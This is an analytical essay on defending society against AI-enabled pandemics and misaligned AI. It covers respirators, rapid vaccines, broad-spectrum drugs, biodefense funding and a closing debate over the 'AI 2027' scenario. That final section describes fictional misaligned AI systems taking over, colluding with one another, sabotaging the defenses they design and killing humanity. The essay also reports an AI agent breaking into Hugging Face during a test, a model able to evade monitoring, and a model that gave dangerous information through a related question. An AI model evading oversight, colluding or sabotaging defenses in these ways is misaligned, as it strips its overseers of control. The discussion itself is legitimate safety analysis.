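A respirator is a mask that seals against the face so the wearer breathes only filtered air. The disposable kind, known in the United States as an N95, filters out at least 95% of particles. A reusable respirator has a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, and one worker can wear it for months. American workplace regulators assume that either kind, if it fits well, cuts the concentration of particles the wearer inhales to a tenth of that in the surrounding air.

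People take their masks off to eat, drink or talk. If a respirator cuts what someone inhales by 90%, wearing it for 80% of the time they are exposed still leaves them inhaling 28% of what they would have without it (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). Beards break the seal, and many reusable models have a valve that lets the wearer's breath out unfiltered, so they protect other people less.

Respirators matter most for people who have to keep working during a severe epidemic. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, counted about 55 million essential workers in the United States in 2020, using a broad definition that included food, transport and health care. If each used one disposable respirator a day, they would need 5.5 billion in 100 days. Giving each worker one reusable respirator would cost $1.65 billion, assuming a price of $30 each, plus the cost of spare filters.

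Stockpiles have been far smaller than this. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion N95s in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1% of that. The government had not replaced most of the roughly 85 million it gave out from the stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic. Factories can't fill such a gap quickly. Blueprint Biosecurity concluded in a 2024 report, quoted by Longterm Wiki, that the industry "cannot produce a sufficient amount of high quality respiratory PPE" for future pandemics. Reusable respirators are the obvious answer because a warehouse can hold enough for a whole workforce, but someone has to buy them and teach people to fit them before the epidemic begins.

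### A vaccine in 100 days

Masks and clean air slow an epidemic while scientists develop a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorized about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to cut this time to 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a fund based in Oslo, leads much of the work.

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested the idea in 2026. The Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine, caused the outbreak, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in mid-May. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the first 100 days from inside CEPI. The later dates come from Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial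 in DRC* (2026) and CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

| Days since the emergency declaration | Progress |
|---|---|
| 3 | CEPI activates six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial experts that it had set up in advance |
| 14 | Three vaccine developers have funding |
| 77 | Two new vaccines are in their first human trials |
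| 100 | No vaccine against Bundibugyo has approval |
| 162 | A trial of whether vaccines prevent the disease begins, using Ervebo, a vaccine against a related Ebola virus |
| 197 | The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joins that trial |

The early steps were fast. Researchers injected the first volunteers 80 days after the Congo reported its first case, less than half the time this took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. The Serum Institute of India made enough of the active ingredient for the first trials in 14 days.

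But the epidemic grew faster. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports that the Congo had confirmed over 7,200 cases by September 13. By November 30 it had confirmed over 12,100, with nearly 6,000 deaths. The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses of a vaccine by then, but nobody yet knew whether it worked.

Lurie and Kelland say the late-stage trials could be delayed mainly by a lack of money, since CEPI still needed $128 million in August. They also describe weak case reporting and contact tracing in the affected region. This slows both the response and the trial, which vaccinates contacts of confirmed patients after health workers find them. They still consider 100 days achievable. That seems optimistic when a vaccine designed for the virus took 197 days just to enter an efficacy trial, though a pandemic that threatened rich countries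 would attract money much sooner.

CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, said that even on the fastest schedules new vaccines would miss the earliest phase of the outbreak (*New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses*, 2026). Existing vaccines may fill some of that gap. CEPI gave four research groups $4.17 million to check whether blood from thousands of people who had received vaccines such as Ervebo also reacts to the Bundibugyo virus.

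### Which steps AI has shortened

A new vaccine goes through design, animal tests, production of a trial batch, small safety trials, larger trials to test whether it works, approval, mass production and delivery. By 2026, AI had clearly helped with design. eWeek's *Early AI Vaccine Trial Could Reshape How Australia Plans for Future Outbreaks* notes that a vaccine designed on a computer still has to go through the later steps.

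Faster vaccine design would save little time in an emergency, because design is already fast. Moderna settled on its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's sequence in January 2020, so AI could have cut at most two days from the design stage. Testing and production took almost all of the following 11 months.

AI is more useful for designing vaccines before an outbreak. It can compare thousands of related viruses and pick out parts that rarely change, so that one vaccine might protect against a whole family, including members nobody has discovered. Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) describes the first human trial of a vaccine with an AI-designed key component. The vaccine, from the University of Cambridge, targets the family that includes the SARS and Covid-19 viruses. It was safe and produced antibodies that recognized several members of the family,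 but the immune response was modest, and nobody has tested whether it prevents infection.

These vaccines still spend years in trials. Another candidate for the same virus family, designed on a computer, entered a trial with about 368 adults in January 2026, and the Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) reports that results are expected by 2028. Recruitment can be quick. A vaccine against all types of flu filled its first trial in two months, according to SynBioBeta's *Centivax Fully Enrolls 180-Subject Universal Flu Vaccine Trial* (2026). Researchers then have to wait to see whether side effects appear and how long the protection lasts. With a family-wide vaccine, they can do this before an epidemic, and a vaccine that had already passed its trials could go straight to mass production.

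### Balvi's open-source projects

Buterin has funded several of these defenses through his fund Balvi, using a 2021 windfall from the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. Balvi requires the projects it funds to be open source. They include far-UVC research, masks, cheap rapid tests, and air filters and monitors in India, Sri Lanka and the United States. Balvi also funds EPIWATCH, which scans public data for early signs of epidemics, and gave $15 million for research on airborne pathogens at the University of California San Diego, according to Millionminer's *Vitalik Buterin's fund donates 15M in USD to airborne pathogen research* (2023).

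One of its vaccine projects has reached human trials. PopVax, a company in Hyderabad, India, designed a Covid-19 vaccine meant to keep working as the virus mutates. The vaccine contains RNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a ball-shaped particle covered in copies of a viral protein. Sankaran (2026), the company's founder, reports in *PopVax Goes Clinical* that in mice the vaccine produced over 20 times as many neutralizing antibodies as the same dose of RNA from an approved first-generation vaccine. Sankaran also says PopVax can make a batch in a week, while Merck's vaccine against the papillomavirus, which uses similar particles made outside the body, can take four years.

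The trial began in Melbourne on August 31, 2026, and will enroll 36 healthy adults. By October 6, 14 had received a dose, with no serious side effects. The results so far provide almost no evidence about whether the vaccine protects people. It is one of many candidates. Bastian (2026), in *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax*, counted 11 trials of next-generation Covid-19 vaccines in six countries that were recruiting or about to start.

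PopVax plans to publish the design after this first trial. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reports that Buterin called the project a real example of d/acc, because open designs let people everywhere help make vaccines and study their effects. Another manufacturer can skip years of research by using a published design, but still needs a sterile factory, trained staff and a regulator's approval. In his 2023 essay, Buterin hoped that people around the world could have locally made vaccines within a month of a pandemic starting. PopVax has the one-week production this would require, but took about five years to get from Sankaran's first idea to the first volunteer.

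### Drugs that work against many viruses

A broad-spectrum drug could start protecting people on the first day of an epidemic if it were already in pharmacies. Intercept describes drugs that block human proteins many viruses need in order to multiply, drugs that coat the inside of the nose so that viruses can't get in, and drugs that keep the innate immune system, the body's general first defense, on alert. ENA Respiratory (2026) announced in January that it had given the first participants in a mid-stage trial a drug of this last kind, a nasal powder that people would take once a week.

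The same breadth makes these drugs risky. Keeping the immune system constantly active may cause inflammation, and the human proteins that viruses exploit have other functions. Healthy people would take the drugs for long periods, so regulators will tolerate very few side effects and will want large trials. Intercept hopes to have mid-stage results for its first candidates in three to four years, and expects better candidates to take more than five to seven years to reach the market. If powerful biological AI spreads in the next year or two, these drugs will probably come too late for the first dangerous period.

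### Combining partial measures

None of these defenses has to stop an epidemic by itself. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would normally infect three others. Two independent measures, such as clean air and respirators, each cut transmission by 45%. Either one alone leaves the reproduction number at 1.65, and the epidemic keeps growing. Together they give

3 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.91

and the epidemic shrinks.

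This assumes that everyone has both measures. If each one protects only a random half of the population, it cuts transmission by 22.5% on average, and the reproduction number is 3 × 0.775 × 0.775 ≈ 1.80. If the same half gets both measures and the other half gets neither, the reproduction number is about 1.95.

If 1,000 people were infected at the start, the tenth round of infections would include fewer than 400 people at a reproduction number of 0.91 and about 360,000 at 1.80, ignoring immunity gained along the way. To bring the reproduction number below 1 with only half the population covered, each measure would have to be about 85% effective for the people it protects.

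Intercept therefore aims for stronger products as well as more users. Its targets are a drug or vaccine that prevents over 75% of symptomatic infections and that about 60% of people would take, and air cleaning that removes over 75% of infectious particles in over half of the indoor spaces that matter. At exactly these levels, the drug or vaccine would cut transmission by 45% and the air cleaning by 37.5%, leaving a reproduction number of 1.03 for the same virus. Covering 60% of the indoor spaces instead of 50% would lower it to 0.91. The targets are about right for a virus this contagious, with almost no margin, but they would fail against measles, which can infect more than ten people per case.

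The calculation also generously treats infections prevented and particles removed as transmission prevented. But people without symptoms can infect others, and filters do little for two people talking face to face. Many infections happen at home, where few people will install special equipment. On the other hand, people change their behavior during a frightening epidemic, as Buterin's 2042 scenario assumes.

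### One attacker and millions of buildings

An attacker needs only one pathogen, while defenders have to equip millions of buildings and people. American commercial buildings had about 97 billion square feet of floor space in 2018. If one far-UVC lamp served 500 square feet, covering that space would take 194 million lamps. Before installation, the lamps would cost $97 billion at $500 each, or $39 billion at $200 each. They would need replacing about every five years.

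However, defenders can use the same equipment against every airborne pathogen, including those nobody has invented yet. An attacker may be able to alter a virus so that existing vaccines no longer work against it, but making one that gets through a good filter is much harder because filters trap particles physically. The equipment could also recover some of its cost in years without an attack by preventing ordinary respiratory infections, which Intercept estimates cost the world about $600 billion a year in lost productivity. If the American share is a quarter, or $150 billion, lamps costing $19 billion a year would pay for themselves by preventing about one infection in eight. The Australian trial did not settle whether lamps can prevent that many.

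Attackers could instead choose a disease that doesn't spread through the air. Bundibugyo spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so air filters would have done little to slow it in the Congo. Health workers there needed gloves, gowns, safe burials and a vaccine. Clean air is still a sensible priority because airborne viruses can spread between strangers who never touch, which makes them the hardest to contain by contact tracing.

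The larger disadvantage for defenders is time, because an attacker chooses when to begin and most of this equipment has to be in place by then. Nobody could manufacture and install 194 million lamps in time, even with ten extra days of warning from better sewage monitoring.

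## Paying for defenses: the OpenAI Foundation and biodefense companies

Somebody has to pay for lamps, respirators and sewage monitoring years before an attack, and few people have wanted to. The largest new source of money is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT. Several startups are also trying to make a business of biological defense. Both still depend on governments, because the foundation's grants are too small to protect a whole country and the startups' most likely customers are governments.

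### Why defenses go unfunded

Suppose an early-warning network costs $10 million a year and saves each of 1,000 companies $100,000 a year in expected losses. Together they gain $100 million, ten times the cost. But no company will spend $10 million to save $100,000, and each does best if the other 999 pay, because a public warning reaches everyone. Economists call such a warning a public good, and governments usually pay for public goods with taxes so that nobody can opt out. A bank that secures its own computers keeps much more of the benefit, which is one reason cybersecurity is a much larger industry than sewage monitoring.

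Demand for defenses also tends to rise after a disaster. American spending on biodefense grew from about $700 million in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, to about $4 billion in 2002 and almost $8 billion in 2005. Much of the new money went to defenses against anthrax. A congressional investigation found in 2021 that one company's anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for a decade. This may help explain why the stockpile held so few respirators when Covid-19 arrived.

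The organizations with the weakest defenses often have the least to spend. A small water company that hires a security engineer may have to put off replacing its pipes. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends using AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying independent experts who find flaws in software that technology companies don't make. Few of these organizations could afford to do either on their own.

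### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation could afford to spend a great deal on defenses. According to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. After OpenAI's restructuring that October, it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation.

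The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for two causes, curing diseases and AI resilience. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) mistakenly assigns the whole amount to resilience. The Foundation hasn't announced how it will divide the money, and Newsday reported that it had given no timetable. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, set a nearer target of at least $1 billion over the next year. That figure covers all of its programs, including work on jobs and grants to community groups.

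Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, heads the resilience program. According to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants by mid-2026. Not all of this money is for the kinds of defense described so far, because the program covers four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models themselves, and AI's effects on young people. In biology, it favors defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cybersecurity, it plans to concentrate on organizations that can't pay for their own protection.

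Zaremba compares AI to electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions until cities and companies developed insulated wiring, circuit breakers, safety codes and independent testing laboratories. That took decades, and Zaremba thinks the same work for AI must be done in years. Much of the work on electricity depended on legal authority rather than money. A foundation can pay for a testing laboratory, but it can't require builders to follow a safety code.

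One of the resilience grants gives SecureBio, the nonprofit that runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, $17.2 million to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. If infections double every three days, an epidemic grows about 13-fold in the 11 days saved. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computers, with little new research.

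The grant will also raise sequencing to 80 billion fragments a week. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but it had been processing far fewer because the materials cost too much. At the $1 per million fragments assumed earlier, 80 billion a week would cost about $4.2 million a year. The grant will also extend nasal swab collection to three more cities and pay outside testers to look for ways an attacker could evade the system. SecureBio says a network able to protect a whole country would need far more money, and it hopes to show governments how much.

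The Foundation has announced larger sums for medicine. It gave $40 million to a single cancer center in North Carolina for vaccine research (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, on the grounds that no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. The Foundation also gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

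By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That is a sharp increase from the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025. At this pace, it would still need almost 17 years to approve $25 billion, even if every grant counted toward the two causes. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so what the Foundation spends in the next year or two matters much more for defense than the total it has promised.

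### Startups waiting for a customer

Private investors have put smaller amounts into biodefense companies. OpenAI, the company rather than the Foundation, backed two of them in late 2025. Valthos, a New York company that makes biosecurity software, raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments for biological threats, raised $15 million in a round that OpenAI led, according to *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said one of the best ways to reduce risk was "more technology". Aclid, which sells software for screening DNA orders, has raised $4 million.

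Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people find co-founders and start companies, applied Buterin's idea more directly through def/acc, a program for founders who want to build defensive technology. Such a program can produce more companies, but they still have to find customers.

Valthos has modeled itself on Palantir, a software company that built its early business on American security agencies. Palantir grew during the surge in spending after September 11, when homeland security funding rose from $16 billion to $69 billion. Biodefense has had no recent increase like that. If a startup can survive for three years on its investors' money, and there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that makes governments start buying, the chance that the attack comes in time to save the company is about 14%. Venture capitalists can accept those odds because one success may pay for many failures.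 The arrangement works badly for everyone else, because the company gets its large orders only after the attack its product should have helped to contain.

Regulation can create customers for biodefense companies even if no disaster occurs. New American rules require DNA suppliers to screen orders with verified software. This should help Aclid, which sells such software, more than another round of investment would, although Aclid has to compete with free programs. No similar rule requires anyone to buy products from Valthos or Red Queen Bio.

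### Letting donors decide together

Buterin has looked for ways to fund public goods without either investors or governments. Gitcoin Grants, which he advised, uses a method called quadratic funding to divide a pool of matching money. If donors give a project amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's ideal total is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project that gets $1 from each of 100 people should therefore receive $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool, while a project that gets $100 from one person gets no match. The formula assumes that many small gifts are evidence that many people benefit. If the pool is too small, Gitcoin scales the matching payments down.

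Under quadratic funding, one person with 100 fake accounts can turn $100 into $10,000. Zero-knowledge proofs that each donor is a real person could make this harder. Quadratic funding also favors projects that donors have heard of, which puts technical work that few people care strongly about, such as preparing sewage samples in a laboratory, at a disadvantage. Balvi, Buterin's biodefense fund, avoided this problem by spending one large windfall on projects it chose itself. That worked well for PopVax and for air filters, but other causes can't count on a windfall.

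### Government budgets

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is the main American agency that pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for use against pathogens. A related program, Project BioShield, buys the finished products. The Trump administration proposed large 2026 cuts to BARDA, Project BioShield and the CDC, which runs most of the country's disease monitoring. Congress rejected nearly all of the cuts.

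| Agency or program | Proposed cut for 2026 | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $361 million, about 36% | A slight increase |
| Project BioShield | $100 million | A slight increase |
| CDC | $5.4 billion, about half | No cut |

The proposed cut to BARDA was more than 20 times SecureBio's grant, and the proposed cut to the CDC was about 40 times the $130 million in resilience grants that Zaremba described. If Congress had agreed to the cuts, philanthropy could not have replaced the money. The administration could still cut some projects without Congress, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna made against Covid-19, for respiratory viruses.

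Uncertainty does damage even when the cuts don't happen. A company deciding whether to spend five years on a drug that only BARDA would buy has to consider that BARDA might lose a third of its budget before the drug is ready.

In October 2026 the British government committed £100 million to a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million, all of it in credits and access to their models.

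### When AI companies pay for the remedy

Much of what AI companies give to defense is subsidized access to their own models. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help hospitals, utilities and other essential services defend their computers. The commitment will consist of subsidized access to its cybersecurity models, along with training, technical support and partnerships, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The company also sponsors access to a biology model for approved developers of biological defenses, as it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Providing this access costs a company less than the list price and may win it future customers. But access does little for a water company with nobody to use the models, so the training and support may be the most valuable part of the $1 billion commitment.

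Much less cash has been available for shared work. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies started in late 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

One criticism is that these companies profit from creating a danger and then take credit for paying to reduce it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its $1 billion while launching Astra, a model that can sometimes evade human monitoring. Two months earlier, one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. When an OpenAI employee first talked to SecureBio in 2025 about models that might help people start pandemics, SecureBio's staff mainly suggested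 not building such models.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that its rivals were developing the same abilities, so the world would have needed better defenses even if OpenAI had stopped. That is a good reason for SecureBio to take the money but a weaker defense of OpenAI, because every leading company can say the same about the others. When a capability first appears also affects when open-weight developers can copy it. A six-month delay by the leader would give defenders the full six months if its rivals were further behind than that, but almost nothing if a rival were about to release an equivalent model.

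The grant also creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks and might hesitate to criticize a company whose foundation pays for its other work. The Foundation and the company have almost the same board. SecureBio says that the grant pays only for detection, that a separate team with its own leadership and budget does the testing, and that the terms don't limit what anyone there may publish. In April 2026, while the Foundation was still considering the grant, the testing team published a critical evaluation of GPT-5.5. The team found that the model sometimes seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then answered a closely related one that gave away the same information. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the team's criticism could still soften gradually over several years of grants. OpenAI also pays for the evaluations, which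 is arguably a closer tie than the grant.

A more worrying problem is that grants may give companies political cover. A company facing new regulation can point to the defenses it or its foundation has funded, and legislators may be satisfied with much less than the risk requires. The Foundation's $130 million in resilience grants is less than 0.1% of its assets. Making AI companies pay for defenses seems fair, but they now decide how much to pay and for what. A tax or Buterin's liability rules would at least stop them from choosing the amount.

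Funding also depends on the price of AI shares. In September 2026, Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety philanthropy was on hold until two companies went public. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in one company. If AI shares fell by half, donors would have much less to give, but attackers could still use the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

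### Many agencies or one order

Only governments can both raise money on the scale of the CDC's budget and require people to use the defenses that money pays for. Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak public investment mainly on the number of bodies that have to cooperate, whereas a restriction needs only one order. Over decades, added procedures have given more people in the American government the power to block or delay such investment. A restriction also feels fair because it puts the burden on the companies creating the risk.

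Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. The Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models took effect immediately, while the replacement for the DNA screening rules came 15 months late, even though it didn't require a vote in Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits of AI companies and legal protection for safety researchers.

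Relying on several agencies is riskier when their tasks depend on one another. Suppose five agencies each have an 80% chance of doing their part. If a program needs all five to succeed, its chance of success is 33%. DNA screening is partly like this, because someone has to write the rules, test the software, check the suppliers and investigate suspicious orders. But if the five agencies run separate defenses that each help a little, four will succeed on average, and the chance that all five fail is about one in 3,000. Governments with limited competence should therefore prefer defenses that work independently, such as air filters in schools and respirators in warehouses, over programs with many connected steps.

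Poor coordination can't be the whole explanation, either. After the anthrax letters, the same government multiplied its biodefense spending more than fivefold in a year. It acted quickly once voters were frightened, but then spent too much on the threat they had just seen. Kennedy's decision on mRNA vaccines shows that a single official can cancel a defense as easily as restrict a technology. Multi-year contracts would make defenses harder to cancel and give companies like Red Queen Bio a customer before the next attack, but Congress would have to approve the money in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

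## Buterin and the authors of "AI 2027": defense against superhuman AI

The defenses described so far mostly protect people from other people who use AI. Toner leaves misaligned AI out of her case for resilience, but Buterin addresses it. In July 2025 he argued that cleaner air, secure software and loyal AI assistants could help people survive an attack by AI systems far more capable than any human. He was responding to "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the discussion.

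### How humanity loses in the scenario

"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By late 2027 its best system has goals that conflict with its developers'. Researchers notice warning signs, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes to keep using the system, which then designs a stronger successor to serve its own goals. The successor gives such good advice that officials come to trust it with much of the economy and the armed forces.

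The leading Chinese system is misaligned too, and the two systems make a deal. Their governments replace both with a joint system, Consensus-1, believing that this ends an arms race. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors. In the scenario's second ending, OpenBrain slows down in time and people stay in control.

Buterin expects slower progress than "AI 2027" describes, and Kokotajlo says he does too. But for the sake of argument, Buterin accepts the scenario's pace and asks why only one side benefits from it. By 2029 the scenario's world can cure cancer and aging, yet people's defenses have hardly improved. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can surely install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

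### Biology, software and persuasion

Buterin guesses that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne virus fourfold. Tests that quickly told infected people to stay home could cut it another threefold, and strengthening the airways' immune defenses could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction. A disease as contagious as measles, which one person can pass to about 15 others if nobody is immune, would then die out. But Buterin's range is 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end measles would keep spreading. Meeting Intercept's already ambitious targets for its drugs and air cleaning would cut spread only about threefold.

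Buterin admits that these measures would not stop tiny killer drones or "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. But he doesn't think the defense has to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might not attack if there were a good chance of partial failure. Kokotajlo agrees that real events would probably be messier than his story, but he still expects the AI to win because it would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

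Buterin thinks defenders have the long-run advantage in cybersecurity. If only attackers have a superhuman tool for finding flaws, they will find many, but once developers have one too, they can run it on every program before releasing it. Buterin expects flaws to remain in unimportant software, and wherever people's wishes are too complicated to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He argues that if millions of superhuman AI systems could not write secure code for those systems, superintelligence would be much weaker than "AI 2027" claims. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries have since made this more believable, at least for crashes and memory errors. Buterin also wants hardware that its owners can verify, since secure software is little use on a chip that someone has tampered with.

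Buterin proposes countering superhuman persuasion with an AI that runs on a person's own device and acts in that person's interests. A person facing a superhuman manipulator would then have the help of an AI that is only slightly less capable. An early example is a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for suspicious links and rumors. Buterin doubts that everyone could have such an AI within a few years, but he thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key programmers did.

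These defenses work only if Consensus-1 does not control every police force and army, cannot disable all the defenses at once by hacking, and has not persuaded people that they need no defenses.

### Sheep and wolves

Buterin's general advice is to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting down threats. Hunting down every threat requires a central power that watches everyone. Rival countries would fear that power and arm themselves against it, and a hostile AI could capture it and use it to attack. Protective measures such as air filters in schools don't give an AI any power over people.

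Kokotajlo would also prefer defense where it works, but thinks some threats can only be stopped at the source. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He puts superintelligence in the same category. People may be able to live with some weaker misaligned AI systems, but the most powerful ones at any given time have to be trustworthy.

He also points out that a country could survive the first attack and still lose the war. France, for example, might have a power grid that no AI could hack but be defeated by an army of robots built in the United States and China. That gap seems to me too large for filters and secure software to close.

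Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the exchange, replies that Buterin's first condition is meant to cover this case, because a country could buy military AI from several companies so that no single system commanded all its forces. Kokotajlo doubts that the American government would accept the delay while racing China, especially once it had decided that OpenBrain's systems were safe.

### Who designs the defenses

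Buterin's argument depends on people having a strong AI on their side. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objects that in "AI 2027" all the best systems belong to one coalition, which would also be designing the vaccines, filters and secure software. If one of these inventions would prevent a takeover, the coalition could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo makes the same point about loyal AI advisers. In the ending where humanity loses, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese AI adviser even if it were nearly as capable.

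Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress, replies that poor work on defenses could reveal that an AI is misaligned. Suppose OpenBrain's staff ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts propose an excellent idea that the AI should have found but didn't list, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the company could investigate and retrain the system.

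Kokotajlo answers with an analogy to OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten good ways to keep the company from gaining unaccountable power, and it might well be pursuing none of them. People would disagree about what that meant, and nothing would happen. Finnveden thinks the analogy fails if all of OpenBrain's staff want the defenses, because they have far more control over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo concedes this, but he was imagining leaders who already trust the AI and a few worried employees who don't. Davidson admits that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort.

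Davidson's check should work best for defenses that people can test without relying on the AI that designed them. A laboratory can measure how much virus a filter removes, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI adviser has left out a decisive argument. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, doubts that even mathematical proofs would help against a superintelligence, because it could exploit errors in the proof checker or in people's understanding of what the proof shows. People already misunderstand what proofs show, so a proof is safest when the statement it proves is short and simple.

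### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, because the hostile one could sabotage the defenders' preparations or think of an attack they hadn't considered. Davidson disagrees, because factories, weapons and defenses all take years to build. If each side needs three years and the defenders start six months late, they will have finished five-sixths of their work when the attacker is ready. This makes him more hopeful about a world in which only one company solves alignment, and he sees it as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

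The two mean different kinds of lead. In the scenario, AI speeds up research on AI methods about 50-fold by late 2027, so a six-month lead would equal about 25 years of research at the ordinary pace. The same lead might matter much less in construction, where both sides have to wait for concrete and machinery. Davidson's argument is therefore good for attacks that need a large industrial buildup, but much weaker for those that need only a clever idea and a small laboratory.

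The size of the advantage also depends on the shape of the growth curve, as Buterin explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. If everyone's power grows exponentially at the same rate, a leader who stays six months ahead always has the same multiple of its rival's power. If growth keeps accelerating, the multiple rises. For illustration, suppose that power is proportional to 1/(T − t), so that it shoots up as the date T approaches. A leader six months ahead then has

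(T − t + 6) / (T − t)

times its rival's power, where T − t is the number of months the leader has left. The ratio is 1.25 with 24 months left, 2 with six months left and 7 with one month left. A single sudden breakthrough could give the leader everything.

Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout this period. But at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

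### Alliances among AI systems

Having more companies helps only if their systems differ. Suppose each of four companies has a 30% chance of building a trustworthy AI. If the chances are independent, at least one succeeds 76% of the time. If all four use the same methods and data, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance stays near 30%. Demski expects a result closer to the second case even with hundreds of companies. But independence also makes it almost certain (over 99%) that at least one of the four AIs is untrustworthy.

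Finnveden adds that several misaligned systems might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why they would not bargain with people instead. One system that changed sides could expose all the others. People can also back their promises with contracts and courts, while AI systems planning to seize power would be breaking the law and lying, so they would have little reason to trust each other. Revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win, for similar reasons.

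Ruthenis thinks such a bargain would be worthless, because people could not enforce it against a superintelligence once it no longer needed them. Finnveden favors trying to make deals but wouldn't rely on them. He thinks it less than 50% likely that people would offer AI systems a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. People might also be unable to tell which system was telling the truth about the others. Davidson accepts that superintelligent systems would eventually get good at making deals and that people might not. But he notes that an AI with modest wants might settle for a small payment from a few people.

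*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with Kokotajlo's team, explores a closer race in which OpenBrain's two American rivals are only one month behind. One of them builds an AI that is on people's side, and two misaligned systems, one American and one Chinese, work together against it. They estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, so they negotiate by threatening war. Humanity survives but keeps only a quarter of the resources of space.

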